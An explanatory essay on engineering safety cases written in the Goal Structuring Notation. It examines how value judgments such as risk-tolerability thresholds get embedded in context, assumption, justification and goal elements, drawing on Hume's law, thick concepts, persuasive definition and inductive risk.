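# Value judgments in goal structures: what justification, assumption and context elements hold, and when they need support of their own

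## Safety arguments and why they need value premises

A safety case (also called an assurance case) is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system can be a railway signal, an aircraft engine controller, a drug pump or an AI model. The company that builds or operates the system usually writes the case, and a third party, most often a regulator, decides whether to accept it. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, links the spread of the practice in Europe to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. The firms involved had safety standards and knew about safety concerns, but had not shown that they had thought the dangers through systematically. Operators used to claim safety by complying with the regulator's rules, but now they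 have to argue that their systems are safe.

Kelly's definition of a safety case requires the argument to show that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". The word "acceptably" matters because, as Kelly explains, absolute safety is unattainable, so the case must convince someone that the system is safe enough when compared with some notion of tolerable risk. Similar wording appears in both early and recent work. *Safety Case Development*, an early paper from the University of York, uses "acceptably safe throughout its life". *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) presents a safety case for an AI model that drives a car, and its top claim is that the model is "sufficiently safe to use". The top claim of a safety case covers both how often a brake fails, which an engineer can measure, and the separate question of whether that rate is low enough.

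### The Goal Structuring Notation

Early safety cases were almost entirely prose, and readers often had to guess how hundreds of pages of analysis supported the conclusion. In the early 1990s, researchers at York tried to fix this by applying the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for laying out arguments. The University of York's case study *The Goal Structuring Notation* recounts that the researchers' industrial partners needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail. The researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering method that breaks a large goal into smaller ones. The result was the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments as diagrams. A group of users and academics published a community standard for it in 2011. The current version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical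 Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body.

By about 2013, the toolmaker Adelard was reporting that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) list GSN as one of the two most widely used notations, alongside Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

The notation has six main elements. The examples in the table come from a diagram in Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), which many later introductions reuse.

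| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a goal follows from the goals beneath it | "Argument over each identified hazard" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree Analysis" |
| Context | Rounded box | Background or a definition | "Tolerability targets" |
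| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left intentionally unsubstantiated | "All hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Rationale | "SIL apportionment is correct and complete" |

The top goal in the diagram is that the control system is acceptably safe to operate. Two context elements beside it point to the system's definition and its operating role. Beneath it, one goal is that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated", and another is that the developers built the software to a safety integrity level (SIL) appropriate to the hazards. A SIL is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be.

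The strategy on the hazard branch is to argue over each hazard in turn, which produces three smaller goals: H1 has been eliminated, H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, and H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year. The evidence at the bottom comes from formal verification (mathematical proof about how the system behaves) and fault tree analysis, which works out how individual failures could combine to cause a hazard.

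Two kinds of link connect the elements. SupportedBy, an arrow with a solid head, runs down the page from a goal to whatever supports it. InContextOf, an arrow with a hollow head, runs sideways to context, assumption and justification elements, which are collectively called contextual elements. An author can put further goals and evidence beneath a goal, but the core notation allows nothing beneath a contextual element.

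SCSC warns that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, also warns that a reader will find it harder to notice what an argument leaves out than to check what is in it.

### From a failure rate to a verdict

One thing an author can easily leave out is a value premise. A descriptive premise is about what is the case: how often a valve sticks, how many people live near the plant. Measurement, calculation or testing can count for or against it. A value premise is about what is acceptable, fair, owed to someone or more important than something else. Every argument for acceptable safety needs at least one, as a very short safety case makes plain:

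1. Hazard H, the system's only hazard, occurs less than once in a million years.
2. A system is acceptably safe if its only hazard occurs less than once in a million years.
3. So the system is acceptably safe.

Without line 2, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose that H would kill twenty people who live beside the plant and get nothing from it. Two reviewers can agree on this, the failure rate and every other fact about the plant, and still disagree about line 3. One thinks a risk this small is tolerable for anybody, while the other thinks people who neither chose a risk nor benefit from it are owed a lower one. More testing would not resolve this, because they do not disagree about anything a test could find.

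Better evidence does not remove the need for line 2 either. If the rate were one in a billion years, nearly everyone would accept the corresponding premise, and an author might not think to write it down, but the argument would still depend on it. This is probably why the gap is easy to overlook in ordinary engineering, where the numbers are often small and the limits familiar.

Established practice differs on what belongs in line 2. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats the answer to "how safe is safe enough?" as dependent on the country and the industry. French railway law requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Another principle, Minimum Endogenous Mortality, compares the added risk with the death rate people already face. A new signaling system that was very safe, but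 slightly less safe than the one it replaced, would fail the French test but could pass the other.

As Kelly would point out, authors seldom have to invent line 2 themselves. Within an industry, definitions of acceptable safety have evolved over time in the form of requirements, development codes and assessment principles, and a safety case has to address the ones that apply. But an author who borrows the premise still relies on it, and a limit that suits one kind of system or group of people may not suit another.

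### Hume's point and Prior's objection

The general rule behind the example goes back to a paragraph by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume noticed that writers on morals would reason about what is and is not the case, and then, without explanation, start drawing conclusions about what ought to be. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, reads this as a point about logic, that a conclusion containing "ought" cannot follow from premises without an "ought", because the conclusion of a valid deduction contains nothing that is not already in its premises.

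In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, who had earlier defended Hume's rule, attacked it. Prior's *The autonomy of ethics* (1960) offered counterexamples, and Pigden sets out three of them:

- Tea-drinking is common in England. So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- No man is over 20 feet tall. So no man over 20 feet tall ought to sit in an ordinary chair.
- Undertakers are church officers. So if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent.

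All three arguments are valid, start from plain facts, and have "ought" in the conclusion. Replying that the tea-drinking conclusion is not really a moral one does not help, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Barriers to Entailment*, a book on Hume's rule, explains. If the "either … or" sentence is not moral, it can be combined with another supposedly non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together, the two premises entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral conclusion.

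The usual reply is that the "ought" in Prior's conclusions is vacuous. Pigden calls a word in a conclusion vacuous when any word of the same grammatical type could replace it and the inference would stay valid. In his example, if tea-drinking is common in England, it also follows that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. The amended rule is that "ought" cannot appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it already appears in the premises. This also deals with the trap, because "ought" appears in the "either … or" premise of the second argument, so nobody has to decide whether that premise counts as moral.

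Pigden's proof of the amended rule assumes that "ought" behaves like an ordinary descriptive word rather than a logical one such as "and" or "not". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz disputes that assumption. The dispute hardly matters for safety cases, because "acceptably safe" is an ordinary predicate, so the proof covers it whoever is right about "ought".

Prior's trick does not help in a safety case. Line 1 of the short argument does entail that either hazard H occurs less than once in a million years or the system is acceptably safe. But it also entails that either the hazard is that rare or the system is *not* acceptably safe. No regulator could license a plant on the basis of either sentence. A safety case has to establish the claim "the system is acceptably safe" by itself, and in that claim the words "acceptably safe" are not vacuous.

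The trap applies more directly to acceptance criteria, the rules or numbers that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk. For one particular system, line 2 means that either its only hazard occurs at least once in a million years, or the system is acceptably safe. An author could establish this from facts alone only by showing that the hazard does occur that often, but then line 1 would be false and the argument would fail. As long as line 1 is true, the criterion depends on a judgment about what is acceptable, even though it contains a number and may look like a technical rule.

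Later work suggests that Prior found a fault in how philosophers had worded the rule but did not refute the rule itself. *Barriers to Consequence* (2010) shows that examples of the same form also defeat theses that seem just as plausible, such as the claim that statements about the past do not entail statements about the future. Russell's *How to prove Hume's Law* (2022) proves a precise version of Hume's rule as one case of a theorem that covers several such theses.

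The rule shows that a safety case needs a value premise, but not that value premises are arbitrary or that nobody can give good reasons for one. By Pigden's account, a conclusion about hedgehogs also needs a premise about hedgehogs, and nobody infers from this that claims about hedgehogs are a matter of taste.

Second, the rule concerns logic alone, and a definition can get around it. Pigden points out that Hume defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approval, and then treated it as a question of fact which qualities have that effect. An engineer can do the same. If a context element defines "acceptably safe" as "having no hazard more frequent than once in a million years", line 3 follows from line 1 by definition and line 2 is unnecessary. But choosing that definition makes the same value judgment that line 2 did, so the reviewer who objected to line 2 will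 now object to the definition.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Value premises can be hard to spot because many do not contain words such as "ought" or "acceptable". Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative terms, such as "good" and "wrong", from thick ones, which both evaluate and describe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same observation about "selfish", which applies to a bad act only if the person also put herself ahead of others to some degree.

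Möller (2009), in *Thick Concepts in Practice*, analyzes risk and safety as concepts of this kind, and the vocabulary of safety cases supports this analysis. Calling a machine "safe" describes it as unlikely to hurt people and also judges that likelihood to be low enough. Calling testing "adequate" describes its extent and judges that extent to be sufficient. An "undue" risk is larger than anyone should have to bear. The control-system diagram uses "sufficiently mitigated" in one goal and "appropriate to hazards involved" in another, and both phrases also combine a description with a value judgment.

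A safety case needs a value premise even if those who reject this account of safety are right that risk is an objective property of the world, independent of what anybody believes. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on PHIL-RISK, a European research project in the philosophy of risk, describes a deep disagreement in the field, in which one camp holds this view. Someone who thinks the risk of crossing a bridge is as objective as the bridge's length still has to decide how much of it is acceptable, because the case has to support the claim that the bridge is "acceptably safe".

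Thick words matter here because they let an argument move from description to evaluation without a visible step. Going down the control-system diagram, "acceptably safe" becomes "sufficiently mitigated" and then "less than one in a million per year". The second step, unlike the first, relies on a judgment that one in a million is sufficient, although both look like routine ways of making the claim more precise. The only trace of that judgment in the diagram is the context element labeled "Tolerability targets", which refers the reader to another document.

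SCSC's standard lets an author leave "safe" undefined in the top goal, on the ground that the supporting argument will give the word its meaning. Someone must then decide what counts as safe enough somewhere below the top goal. If they do so in a contextual element, the core notation provides no place beneath it for their reasons. This may not do any harm, because a reviewer can read a context element as easily as a goal and can ask for the document behind it.

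Anyone who writes or reviews a safety argument therefore has to decide whether placing a value premise in a contextual element shields it from review, and whether the author should rewrite it as a goal, a claim that needs support of its own.

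## What happens to a value judgment placed in each kind of element

What happens to a value judgment depends partly on GSN's rules, which treat context, assumption and justification elements differently. *Goal structuring notation*, a guide by the toolmaker Adelard, lists version 3, the 2021 edition, as the latest version of the standard.

### Links and inheritance

Under SCSC's rules, SupportedBy links can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. InContextOf links can run from a goal or a strategy to any of the three contextual elements. No link in the core notation can start at a contextual element, so an author cannot support one or attach an explanation to it, such as a justification for an assumption. Anyone who wants to explain a risk limit held in a context element has to attach the explanation to the neighboring goal or strategy, where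 readers may not see what it refers to.

A context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal without being repeated, and nothing in that argument should contradict or undermine the link between the goal and its context. A justification applies only to the claim beside it. It explains why the author included the claim or worded it that way, without changing the claim's meaning. If the same reason matters elsewhere in the argument, the author has to state it or link to it again.

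*OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the binding part of the standard into rules that a computer can apply. Under one rule, if an assumption is false, whatever an author states in its context is false too, so much of a safety case can depend on a single assumption. This is stricter than logic requires, since a plant can be safe even when one argument for its safety fails.

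### One sentence in four places

This example uses the value judgment "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is tolerable" and a very small safety case. The top goal is that a plant is acceptably safe. The goal beneath it is that hazard H, the plant's only hazard, has a yearly probability below one in a million. A fault tree analysis supports that lower goal.

**Context.** In a context element, the sentence defines "acceptably safe", so a reviewer who finds the limit too lax can object only to the definition. The sentence might not appear in the diagram, because SCSC advises that a context element pointing to a document should hold a single noun phrase and need not summarize the document. An author who follows this advice will write "Tolerability targets" and leave the number, and any reasons for it, in the document.

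Inheritance can also apply a limit to branches it doesn't fit. The control-system diagram described earlier allows hazard H2 a yearly probability of one in a million and hazard H3 one in a thousand. If "tolerable" were defined at the top as "below one in a million", the H3 branch would contradict that definition.

A value judgment placed in an **assumption** is still a claim that a reviewer can accept or reject, but the author openly declines to support it. The argument then concludes only that the plant is acceptably safe if a one-in-a-million risk is tolerable. This seems the most candid of the three contextual options. However, SCSC's guidance describes assumptions as assertions about "the system, its operating context, users or environment", which all sound like matters of fact, so an author following it might not think to record a judgment about tolerability. Adelard mentions using assumptions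 to mark points that another party is responsible for settling, which fits better and would presumably cover a limit set by a regulator.

**Justification.** Suppose the author adds a strategy, "Argument by comparing the hazard's frequency with the limit", and attaches the sentence to it as a justification. The sentence then gives the author's reason for thinking the comparison is enough, and the argument needs it as a premise. But GSN treats a justification as an explanation, so a reader would expect the argument to hold even if the sentence were deleted.

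SCSC's example of a justification is that "Domain Standard 123" permits the author's way of assigning safety integrity levels. A reader learns from this that somebody approved the method, but not why.

**Goal.** As a goal, the sentence joins the claim about hazard H in supporting the top goal. The author can put reasons beneath it or, if the author has none, add a hollow diamond, GSN's symbol for a claim intentionally left undeveloped. Neither an undeveloped goal nor an assumption has any support, but the diamond marks the argument as incomplete, while an assumption counts as finished. One of the early checks in SCSC's review procedure is for claims with no argument or evidence behind them. A goal with nothing beneath it would fail this check, but an assumption presumably would not.

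SCSC defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, so someone who thinks value judgments are neither might object to putting one in a goal. The same objection would apply to "The plant is acceptably safe", which nobody proposes removing from the top of a safety case.

| Where the sentence goes | How far it applies | What can go beneath it | What a reviewer who rejects it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
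| Context | The whole argument beneath | Nothing | A definition |
| Assumption | The whole argument beneath | Nothing | A condition the author has not supported |
| Justification | The attached element only | Nothing | The author's reason for a step |
| Goal | Any goal it supports | Goals, strategies, solutions | A premise and the reasons for it |

When a justification needs more room, the standard lets an author replace it with an away goal, which repeats a claim from another module of the argument and leaves the supporting reasons in that module. Version 3 also lets authors point from a context link to a separate argument for trusting that link, and lets critics draw a formal challenge to any element. These extensions are all optional, so they are used only if someone notices that the value judgment needs defending.

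### The warnings about context and strategies

SCSC's guidance describes two common errors in using context elements. The first is to use one for something that is meant to support a claim. In SCSC's example, an author claims that a system fails less than once in a million years and attaches the fault tree as context, when it should be a solution. The second is to put "System has no common mode failures" in a context element, when it should be an assumption.

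Applied strictly, the first warning would keep the tolerability sentence out of context elements, because the sentence is one of the two premises for the top goal. But other parts of the standard lead authors to put such sentences there. Older versions of GSN had a separate "criterion" symbol for the test a goal had to meet to count as adequately supported, such as 85% statement coverage in software testing. SCSC now discourages this symbol, saying that a suitably worded context element can replace it "without serious loss of meaning". Even if the meaning survives, readers can no longer pick out the acceptance criteria by their shape.

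SCSC also lists fourteen vague words, including "appropriate" and "effective", and asks authors who use them to add a context element that specifies the meaning "in verifiable terms". "Safe", "acceptable", "adequate" and "sufficient" are not on the list. Following this advice for "appropriate" puts a value judgment into a context element. In the control-system diagram, somebody has to decide which safety integrity level is appropriate to which hazard, and that decision depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

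A strategy can also hide a claim. SCSC says strategies should only describe how an argument proceeds, and warns against "load-bearing" ones that contain part of the argument itself. The goals below won't properly support such a claim, so it will remain "undeveloped, and unacknowledged". Authors can check for this by deleting the strategies, since the claims should still follow logically without them. In the plant example, suppose the strategy had read "Argument that the hazard's frequency is below the tolerable limit of one in a million". Without it, nothing would connect the frequency at the bottom of the argument to the verdict at the top.

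This mistake is easy to make because even a note that seems to describe a routine step can depend on a further premise. SCSC compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working, and gives "Divide both sides by y" as an example. That step is valid only if y is not zero, a condition the example does not state.

### Value judgments in the way a goal is broken down

An author who keeps value judgments out of every contextual element can still make several elsewhere in the argument. If, as SCSC holds, the argument beneath the top goal gives the word "safe" its meaning, whoever chooses the subgoals decides what counts as safe.

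SCSC's main worked example shows how this happens. The top goal is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate within a fictional plant. Context elements explain "press", "operation" and the name of the plant, and the supporting argument has to explain "acceptably safe". One strategy covers the identified operating hazards, and the other covers compliance with safety standards and regulations. The hazard branch has three goals:

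- The hazard of the operator's hands being trapped by the plunger is sufficiently mitigated.
- The same is true of the operator's hands and the drive machinery.
- The same is true of the operator's upper body and the drive machinery.

All three hazards are to the operator. Perhaps nobody else goes near the press, or perhaps the author left out visitors and the fitters who repair it. SCSC did not intend the example to be complete, but a reader of a real diagram like this one could not tell whether the author had found no hazards to other people or had found some and decided they did not matter enough to include.

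The structure also involves a judgment about how to add up risks, because arguing over each hazard means comparing each one with a limit separately. Suppose a plant has 300 independent hazards, each with a yearly probability just under a limit of one in a million. Every branch passes, but the chance that at least one hazard occurs in a given year is about 3 in 10,000. Whether that total is acceptable is a further value question, and no element of the diagram contains it. An author who started from a limit on total risk, or on the risk to the most exposed person, would have drawn different goals.

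Adding steps to an argument does not necessarily make its value judgments explicit. SCSC warns against "leaps of faith", such as supporting "Press is acceptably safe" directly with the claim that a safety cage surrounds the drive belts. It recommends inserting a goal between the two, that the hazard of trapped hands "is sufficiently mitigated". This makes the cage's purpose clearer, but inferring from the cage that the hazard is sufficiently mitigated still requires a judgment about how much protection is enough, and the revised diagram does not include that judgment either.

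### Rival readings of context

So far it has been fairly clear what a context element does, but this is itself a matter of dispute. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, examined the two most authoritative accounts at the time, Kelly's doctoral thesis and version 1 of the standard, and found that neither settles the question. Graydon takes the control-system diagram, in which a context element labeled "Control System Definition" sits beside the top goal, and offers three ways to read it:

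1. The author claims that the system in operation matches the definition. Someone has to check this, because a false premise would undermine the conclusion.
2. The author is identifying which system the argument is about. This is a clarification, and cannot be true or false.
3. The author is pointing to a document in which readers can look up details. The effect on the argument is unclear, since different readers might look up different things.

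A conversation with Kelly suggested a fourth possibility, that the goals below inherit the understanding that the context creates and not the information itself.

Graydon rules out the first reading because it conflicts with SCSC's warning that context should not support a claim. The second and third both remain plausible, and published examples support each. A context element in Kelly's thesis defines "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate of one in a million per flight hour. This clearly fits the second reading and is also a value judgment written as a definition. The "Operating Role and Context" element in the control-system diagram fits the third reading better, because the goal beside it does not mention a role.

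A 2011 proposal that Graydon co-authored nevertheless treats context as a set of claims, as the first reading does. It separates the safety argument from a second argument about how much confidence the safety argument deserves, and the second argument has to show that "all asserted context is true". On this view, someone who attaches a list of hazards as context claims that the document is the right kind of list and that it is good enough for everything the argument uses it for.

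Graydon illustrates the danger with two imaginary reviewers who divide a large safety case between them. Reviewer A reads the hazard list element as explaining what "hazard list" refers to and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B, who is examining a lower part of the argument, reads the same element as a claim that the list is complete and assumes that someone has already checked it. Neither of them checks whether the list is complete, so the system might go into service with a serious hazard unaddressed.

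The example also applies to values. If "Tolerability targets" replaced the hazard list, reviewer A would take it to identify the numbers the author means, while reviewer B would assume that someone had approved them. The error may also be harder to discover afterwards. An accident that nobody had analyzed might reveal a hazard missing from the list. But if a target is too lax, accidents will happen about as often as the safety case allows, so nothing will seem to have gone wrong.

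Both reviewers are hypothetical, and Graydon reports no such case. But version 3 is still ambiguous. It states that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure", which favors the first reading, yet it keeps the warning that Graydon used to exclude that reading. Momcilovic and colleagues, working from version 3, grouped context elements with solutions as references to documents, which is closer to the third reading. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still describes the meaning of notations like GSN as "largely informal".

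### Definitions only: the case of "adequately safe"

Graydon proposes restricting context elements to defining terms. Each would have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase used in the argument and Y is its meaning. Readers would assess the argument as if Y replaced X throughout. Authors could not give a term two definitions that apply to the same element, or define a term using itself. They would also have to avoid wording whose everyday meaning might mislead readers. Any premise would have to go somewhere else, such as in a goal, a justification or an away goal.

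A definition of this sort is neither true nor false, so reviewers A and B no longer disagree about whether it needs checking. Graydon reworks a safety case for an insulin pump to show the effect. The original listed credible hazards as context and left readers to assume that the list was complete. The new version has a separate goal, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", which needs its own evidence.

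In the reworked case, the top goal is that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use", and a context element defines "adequately safe" as satisfying the definition in a relevant standard or guidance document. If a reader substitutes the definition, as Graydon requires, the top goal becomes a factual claim that the pump satisfies a particular document, which evidence could establish. But the argument no longer contains a premise that a pump satisfying the document is safe enough for people with diabetes to use.

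In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a maneuver of this kind, which he called persuasive definition. It changes what a word describes but keeps the approval or disapproval that the word expresses. In one of his examples, people in a community use "cultured" to praise someone who is widely read and knows the arts. A speaker who cares more about imaginative sensitivity then announces that this is true culture. The word is still praise, but it now applies to different people, and the speaker has given no reason why they deserve it.

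"Adequately safe" can work in the same way. The definition gives the phrase a new descriptive meaning, compliance with a document, but a hospital manager who reads the top goal will probably still take it as an assurance that the risk is low enough. In Stevenson's examples, the speaker is trying to change attitudes. Someone writing a safety case may have no such intention, but the effect on the reader can be the same.

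Graydon's rule about misleading wording could prevent this if authors applied it to evaluative words. Graydon followed the rule in changing "credible hazards" to "identified credible hazards", so that nobody would mistake a list of known hazards for a complete one. By the same reasoning, the top goal should read "Insulin pump satisfies the safety definition in standard N". To conclude that the pump is adequately safe, an author would then need another goal, that a pump satisfying standard N is adequately safe, just as Graydon added one for the completeness of the hazard log.

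In a regulated industry, "adequately safe" may be a technical term, and everyone who reads the safety case may know which standard it refers to. If so, the definition misleads nobody. An author can check this by making Graydon's substitution and showing the result to the person who has to approve the pump. If that person asks whether satisfying standard N is good enough, the definition was hiding a value judgment that they had not yet accepted.

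## How to find the value premises in a goal structure

Replacing a term with its definition, as in the insulin pump case, reveals a value judgment only when the diagram contains the definition. Other value judgments are in documents that the diagram cites, or in steps between goals that nobody has put into words. To find them, an author or reviewer can go through the whole structure in this order:

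1. Mark the evaluative words in every element, including the contextual ones. "Acceptable", "sufficient", "adequate", "appropriate" and "tolerable" are the usual ones, but plainer words can do the same work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lets developers accept a hazard's risk without reducing it if the risk is a "small fraction" of the acceptance criterion, and somebody has to decide what is small.
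2. Replace each defined term with its definition and reread the claim. If the evaluative word has disappeared, write down the premise that went with it, which is that anything meeting the definition is safe enough.
3. Open every document that a context element cites and look for the criterion inside it. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) works through an example about fires in a six-kilometer road tunnel. The company that runs the tunnel has a table of five severity classes with a tolerable frequency for each, from once in a thousand years to ten times a year. A safety case for the tunnel might mention only the safety integrity level (SIL) that comes out of this table.
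4. For each statement, ask whether two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it. What a standard permits and what a regulator has approved count as facts here. The two people must also mean the same thing by the words, or the test will pick up mere misunderstandings.
5. For each strategy, ask what value premise would make the step go through. SCSC points out that some strategy always underlies an argument, even if the author has not drawn one, so this question also applies where a goal rests directly on smaller goals.

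The last step is the hardest, because the reader has to supply a missing sentence. Writing the argument out as a proof can help. In *Safety Case Notations*, Holloway did this with an earlier version of the control-system diagram, putting a reason beside each statement. One line gives the probability of hazard H2 as below one in a million per year, with the fault tree analysis as the reason. The next gives one in a million as the upper limit for catastrophic hazards, with "Given" as the reason. The conclusion that H2 is mitigated depends on both lines. The proof puts the limit, which is easy to miss in the diagram, on its own line, where the reader can see that no argument supports it.

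The proof format can still miss a premise. Holloway lists a definition of "acceptably safe" among the givens for the top claim, but no line of the proof uses it. The proof infers the top claim directly from the claims about hazards and software, without stating the premise that a system satisfying both claims is acceptably safe.

### Six kinds of value premise

Safety arguments contain at least six kinds of value premise, and one sentence can belong to several. The most familiar kind is a threshold, such as the tunnel company's table or the control system's figure of one in a million.

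Another kind of value premise determines whose interests count, and how. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, sets the detector's tolerable failure rate at SIL 3 because a collision would endanger fewer people than one involving a passenger train. This fact does not justify SIL 3 without a further premise. Someone whose car has stalled on a level crossing is in about as much danger from either train. Giving that person a less reliable detector because fewer other people share the danger assumes that protection should depend on the total number of people at risk, not on the risk to the most exposed person.

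Some premises weigh benefits against harms. Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns* gives a template for arguing that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", a common British test. For each tolerable risk, whoever writes the argument has to show that the hazard is there because of some benefit, that measures have reduced the risk, and that reducing it further would require "disproportionate expense". A context element defines "disproportionate", and the person who sets that definition decides how much money a given reduction in danger is worth. Kelly and McDermid warn that without an agreed definition, a project may devote very different amounts of effort to risks of the same size.

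Their template also ranks one principle above another. An author has to eliminate an intolerable risk or reduce it to a lower class regardless of cost, which counts only once a risk is tolerable. Someone who thinks cost should always count, or never count, could accept every number in such an argument and still object to its structure.

A comparison needs a baseline, and choosing one can involve a value judgment. Whether a driverless car crashes less often than a human driver is a factual question only after someone has specified which human drivers to compare it with. The average for all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so two engineers with the same crash data can disagree about whether the car should have to beat that average or a sober, attentive driver.

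The remaining kind, how much confidence is enough, is less obvious because it also affects claims that are entirely factual.

### How much confidence is enough

Evidence for a failure rate is never complete, so anyone who asserts the rate might be wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make an ethical judgment when they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

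The stakes determine how probable a claim must be before it should be accepted. Suppose that only the expected harm from error matters, and that wrongly accepting a claim is *k* times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, accepting it has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected harm of *p*. Accepting is better only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). No test of the belt buckles or the drug can measure *k*. It might be 1 for the buckles, so that any probability above 50% would do, and 999 for the drug, which would require more than 99.9%.

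People can also adopt someone else's threshold without thinking about the stakes. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that the three significance levels in common use had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956) that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, then scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Their job is to assign probabilities, and other people can decide what to do with them. Rudner had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that being 90% sure of something differs from accepting a statement about how sure one should be.

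The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion, such as whether an ambiguous tissue sample in a cancer study shows a tumor. A scientist who reports only probabilities has still made choices like this one. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas also argues that science should not even aim to be value-free.

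In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. Henschen thinks they have also failed to refute an objection by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that only decisions about how to act, not decisions about what to believe, presuppose value judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's own argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

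Safety cases probably don't need a resolution, because even the critics' position leaves room for value judgments in them. A regulator who accepts a safety case allows a system to operate, which is a decision about how to act. Even if an author follows Jeffrey and writes a goal such as "There is a 95% probability that hazard H2 meets its limit", the top goal still asserts that the system is acceptably safe. Inferring that from the 95% figure requires the premise that 95% is enough. Holloway raises a similar question about ways of writing safety cases: is it worse for an argument to leave people unconvinced of a true claim, or to convince them of a false one?

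### The control-system diagram, node by node

The diagram in Origin Consulting's standard has 22 elements. The table shows what the search finds in each.

| Elements | Wording or content | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | "acceptably safe to operate" | The verdict, with no strategy drawn between it and G2 and G3 |
| C1, C2 | Operating role; system definition | Descriptions, though the role affects who is exposed |
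| G2 | "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated" | An evaluative word whose meaning depends on C3 |
| C3 | "Tolerability targets (Ref Z)" | Thresholds, in a separate document |
| C4, A1 | Hazards from a functional hazard analysis; "All hazards have been identified" | A judgment about which harms count |
| S1 | "Argument over each identified hazard" | A premise that meeting each limit separately is enough |
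| G4, G5, G6 | H1 eliminated; H2 below one in a million per year; H3 below one in a thousand | Factual claims, whose limits reflect value judgments |
| G3, C5 | "SIL appropriate to hazards involved"; "SIL Guidelines and Processes" | An evaluative word, with thresholds inside the guidelines |
| C6, S2, J1 | Software hazards; argument over allocated SILs; "SIL apportionment is correct and complete" | Factual if the guidelines fix the right SIL, otherwise a value judgment |
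| G7, G8 | Primary protection developed to SIL 4, secondary to SIL 2 | Factual claims |
| Sn1 to Sn4 | Formal verification, fault tree analysis, process evidence | No evaluative words |

**The hazard limits.** Only C3 in the diagram reflects the judgment that the limits for H2 and H3 are low enough. Kelly and McDermid's earlier, more informative version had a justification element giving one in a million per year as the limit for catastrophic hazards, and they described the context as including "the definition of acceptable mitigation". The 2011 diagram and the one in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2018) both lack that justification.

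The diagram also doesn't show why one limit is a thousand times stricter than the other. In Holloway's version, H2 is catastrophic and H3 is major. If whoever set the limits wanted to allow the same expected harm from each hazard, they must have counted a catastrophic accident as a thousand times worse than a major one. If they thought it only a hundred times worse, the limits also reflect a special aversion to large accidents. A reviewer would need the document behind C3 to find out which, and that document might give the limits without the reasons for them.

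S1, the strategy over hazards, raises the same problem as the plant with 300 hazards, because no goal beneath it covers the total risk. O'Reilly's *Answers to Examples*, which gives solutions to exercises in a safety engineering handbook, shows where a limit for a single hazard can come from. One solution starts with a tolerable death rate of one in 100,000 per year and divides it among the ten sources of risk at a place, which allows each source one in a million. With a hundred sources, each would be allowed only one in ten million. The control-system diagram doesn't show whether H2's limit is a share of some total or an independent figure.

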